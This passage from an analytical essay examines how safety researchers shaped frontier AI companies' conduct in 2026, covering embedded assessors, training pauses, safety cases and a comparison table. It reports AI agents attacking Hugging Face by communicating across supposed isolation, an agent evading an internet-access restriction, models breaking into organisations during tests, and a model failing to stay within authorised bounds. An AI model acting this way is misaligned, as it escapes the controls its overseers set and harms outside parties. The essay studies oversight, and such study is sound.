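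These projects are useful, but the assessors work under restrictions that an employee would find strange. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Apollo may speak freely only with staff on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantial discussion.

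Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding makes OpenAI look bad.

Two employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. An assessor limited to approved contacts might never have met them, and they would have needed courage to approach an assessor with the company present. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a check that was first on Amodei's list of tasks for embedded evaluators.

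OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

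Altman had promised outside auditors employee-like access. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called this "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, who was fired with him, watched auditors bargain for small improvements in access during his last week. Given Altman's promise, he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Nobody had a good answer.

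OpenAI has allowed four commissioned studies, which critics rightly say is much less than Altman promised. Anthropic has admitted a team with a general right to look around. Both companies faced the same public alarm and made the same promise on the same day, but Anthropic, which is run by people from the AI safety community, came closer to keeping it. This is some evidence that it matters who runs a company, though Anthropic also had reasons to find it easier to trust an outsider: it had worked with METR for longer and had no breach on the scale of Hugging Face to explain.

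### The breach and the pauses

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

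OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work afterwards. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it said it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had its own reasons for caution, because its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

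On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India. The company then said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, until it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

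Days later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI authorised it to do.

These decisions pass the first two tests of influence. OpenAI gave up training time and a planned release during the closest competition it had ever faced. They do less well on the third test, because the company decides when a pause ends. OpenAI resumed its biggest run ten days after announcing the August pause, and needed another within a month.

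The order of events suggests that insiders did not start the pauses. Neither the two employees' warning nor the server crash in early July had stopped OpenAI's tests for more than a few days. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, and by August OpenAI was pausing work on its most valuable models. OpenAI had much the same safety staff and the same committee with power over releases throughout.

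An attack on another company is more serious than a crashed server, so publicity doesn't explain the whole difference. But the insiders' arguments had failed before the attack, and the attack then persuaded the executives or frightened them.

Insiders probably did shape what happened next. A company with no safety researchers might only have fixed the hole and put out a statement. OpenAI had people who could read the agents' reasoning, and it had an outside group to call. Somebody also had to devise and run the test of whether GPT-6.1 Astra would stay within its instructions before the executives could act on the result. OpenAI has not said who made the final decision. Fear of a lawsuit would also be enough to explain the decision, since a customer whose agent breaks into somebody else's computers is likely to sue.

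OpenAI also relies more on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Apollo's assignment shows how such an argument is structured. OpenAI claims that training gave its models no reason to subvert their developers, that determined testing has not brought out such behaviour, that the models haven't tried it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The fourth claim provides some protection if any of the others is false. If models hide their reasoning, the fourth claim is false and much of the evidence for the claim about internal use is unreliable.

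Safety cases are a tool used by insiders, and they give an assessor a specific argument to challenge. If OpenAI delayed a model because an outsider had found a flaw in a safety case, that would be a stronger sign of influence. OpenAI plans to tell Transluce in early 2027 how test results affect its release decisions, which could produce some evidence on this.

Regulators acted too late to have directly caused the August pauses, though executives could anticipate their involvement. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, and the Federal Trade Commission was already looking into the whole industry. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that called for outside auditors. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face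 incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI said its assessor agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's more demanding promise of 12 September. Government pressure can thus make a company act while also giving it an easier standard to meet.

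### Amodei's call to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* was the boldest public step any insider took in 2026. Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and the growing ability of AI to build its successors, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He proposed embedded evaluators first, then common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

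Amodei had opposed earlier calls for a pause because he didn't know what anyone would do with the extra time. He compared studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

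Staff can claim some credit for this essay. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' July open letter and linked to it. This is unusually direct evidence that employees changed how a chief executive described the problem, even if the attack did more to change his mind.

In response to Dario Amodei's proposal, Sam Altman endorsed pacing and embedded evaluators, while Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" without proposing a policy. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither fully endorsed the proposal, and that Anthropic and xAI were raising money for more capable systems at the same time.

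In November Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the automation of AI research and the overall pace of progress. He wanted states to remain free to go further and companies to remain liable for harm. This is a clear change from 2024, when Anthropic objected to California acting before any harm had occurred. Mowshowitz agrees with much of the proposal but doubts the risk assessments would be effective, because a determined company could easily game them.

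There is no sign yet that the call has slowed Anthropic down. METR found that the company's pace of development had roughly doubled in a year and thought it could increase further by default. Amodei published his essay while METR was doing its assessment, so the finding is only early evidence of whether he will keep his promise. He acknowledges "a real tension" in his strategy, since a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

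### Meta and xAI

If insiders make a large difference, companies with few of them should behave worse. Meta and xAI are the obvious companies to check. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, dismissed the idea of extinction from AI, and Musk did not staff xAI with the AI safety community's leading researchers.

The two companies' published commitments look much like the others'. Both have frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and both signed the White House accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Meta took part in METR's study of internal models. In September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, though he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. A company can evidently take all these steps without many people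 from the AI safety community.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ from other frontier AI companies mainly in what they let outsiders see. The most detailed public evidence about failures inside AI companies comes from these two, and they made the strongest promises about embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz finds their risk reports very informative and often embarrassing to the companies. He worries that Meta or xAI could meet the same requirement with a report that disclosed little.

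The comparison is weak evidence because the two companies also differ from the others in their leadership, their products and how close they are to the frontier. A company behind the frontier has less dangerous models and fewer occasions to withhold one. The safety community also influenced xAI, because Musk got his fear of AGI from it.

The spread of safety practices makes the comparison even harder. If Meta adopted its framework because Anthropic had made frameworks normal, the insiders succeeded, but the two companies look as similar as they would if insiders had made no difference. Companies with fewer safety researchers also find fewer problems to report, so OpenAI and Anthropic may seem to have had more incidents than xAI partly because more people there were looking for them.

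The table shows how each change does on the tests. Insiders have the strongest claim to credit for the measures that burdened their company least. The most burdensome restraint of 2026 came only after a public disaster.

| Measure | Insider role | Cost to the company | Durability | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 framework | Began it, together with METR | Moderate: safeguards and tests; never an announced pause under the pledge | Framework survives; pledge to pause dropped in 2026 | Weak: no law required it |
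| Frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Probably shaped them | Low so far | Still in force | British government requests; competition for staff |
| Frameworks at other companies, and SB 53 | Supplied the model | Low | High for the duty to publish; lower for the contents | Seoul summit; California's legislators |
| METR's access at Anthropic | Began it, before the Hugging Face attack | Staff time, some secrecy, bad publicity | Growing since 2025, but at Anthropic's invitation | Government testing; public alarm explains some of the 2026 expansion |
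| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Shaped the idea; the company narrowed it | Low to moderate | Pilots, some lasting only weeks | Hugging Face attack; White House accord; lawsuits |
| OpenAI's pauses and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Carried them out and probably shaped them | High: training time and a planned release | OpenAI can end them at will | Hugging Face attack; fear of liability and regulators |
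| Anthropic's pauses | Ordered them, as the company's leaders | Moderate: several weeks of some training and tests | Temporary | Its own models' break-ins; Hugging Face attack |
| Amodei's call to slow down | Began it; staff supplied the phrase | None visible yet | Too early to tell | Hugging Face attack, which he cites himself |
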